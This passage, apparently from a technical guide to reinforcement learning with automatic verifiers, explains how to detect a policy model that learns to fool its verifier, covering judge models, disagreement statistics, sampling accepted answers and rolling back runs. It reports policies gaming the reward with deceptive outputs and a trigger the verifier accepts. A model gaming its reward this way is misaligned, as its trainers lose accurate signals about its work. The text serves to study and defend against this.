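Wrong reference answers also cause systematic errors. In one study, researchers replaced references with wrong answers that the policy itself had given. The policy's average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 1.5 points lower when 10% of the references were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all were. A better verifier cannot recover this loss, because it would more reliably reward answers that match the wrong references.

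### What to monitor during a run

The training reward rises both when the policy improves and when it learns to fool the verifier, so the reward alone is not enough to detect exploitation. Checking responses with a separate judge, as Huang and colleagues did, gives better warning. At the GPT-4o prices that Chen and colleagues paid, checking 1,000 responses at each of 50 checkpoints would cost about $107.

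If the verifier and the judge disagree on 5% of 1,000 responses, the standard error of the difference between their average rewards is about 0.7 points. A gap that grows by two points or more deserves investigation. The team should also count the disagreements in each direction, because a rise in false positives doesn't change the verifier's average reward if false negatives rise equally.

The separate judge should come from a different model family. It can be fooled too, so people should still read some of the responses. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, GPT-4o accepted an average of 14.6% of deceptive outputs. Reading a sample of accepted responses is the most direct way to find false positives. If 1% of accepted responses are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong response.

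At regular intervals, the team should record:

- the false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's current responses, for each type of answer
- the share of responses that are empty, truncated, repetitive or unusually short
- the share of groups in which every response receives the same reward, separated into all accepted and all rejected
- accuracy on held-out questions, graded by people or by a different verifier.

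A sudden rise in groups with eight accepted responses could mean that the policy has learned to answer the questions correctly or that it has found an output the verifier always accepts. Reading a few of those groups usually shows which. A question whose responses are always rejected may be too hard, or it may have a wrong reference answer or an answer form the verifier cannot handle.

If the policy begins to exploit the verifier, the team should stop the run and return to a checkpoint from before the rewards separated. It can then label the deceptive responses incorrect, add them to the verifier's training data and test the new version before resuming. Correcting the rewards while the run continues may not be enough. In the arithmetic experiments, researchers replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. Where the score had stalled, using the perfect verifier every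 ten steps allowed it to improve, but with a delay. Preventing a collapse required the perfect verifier every second step, and the policy still kept producing the trigger.
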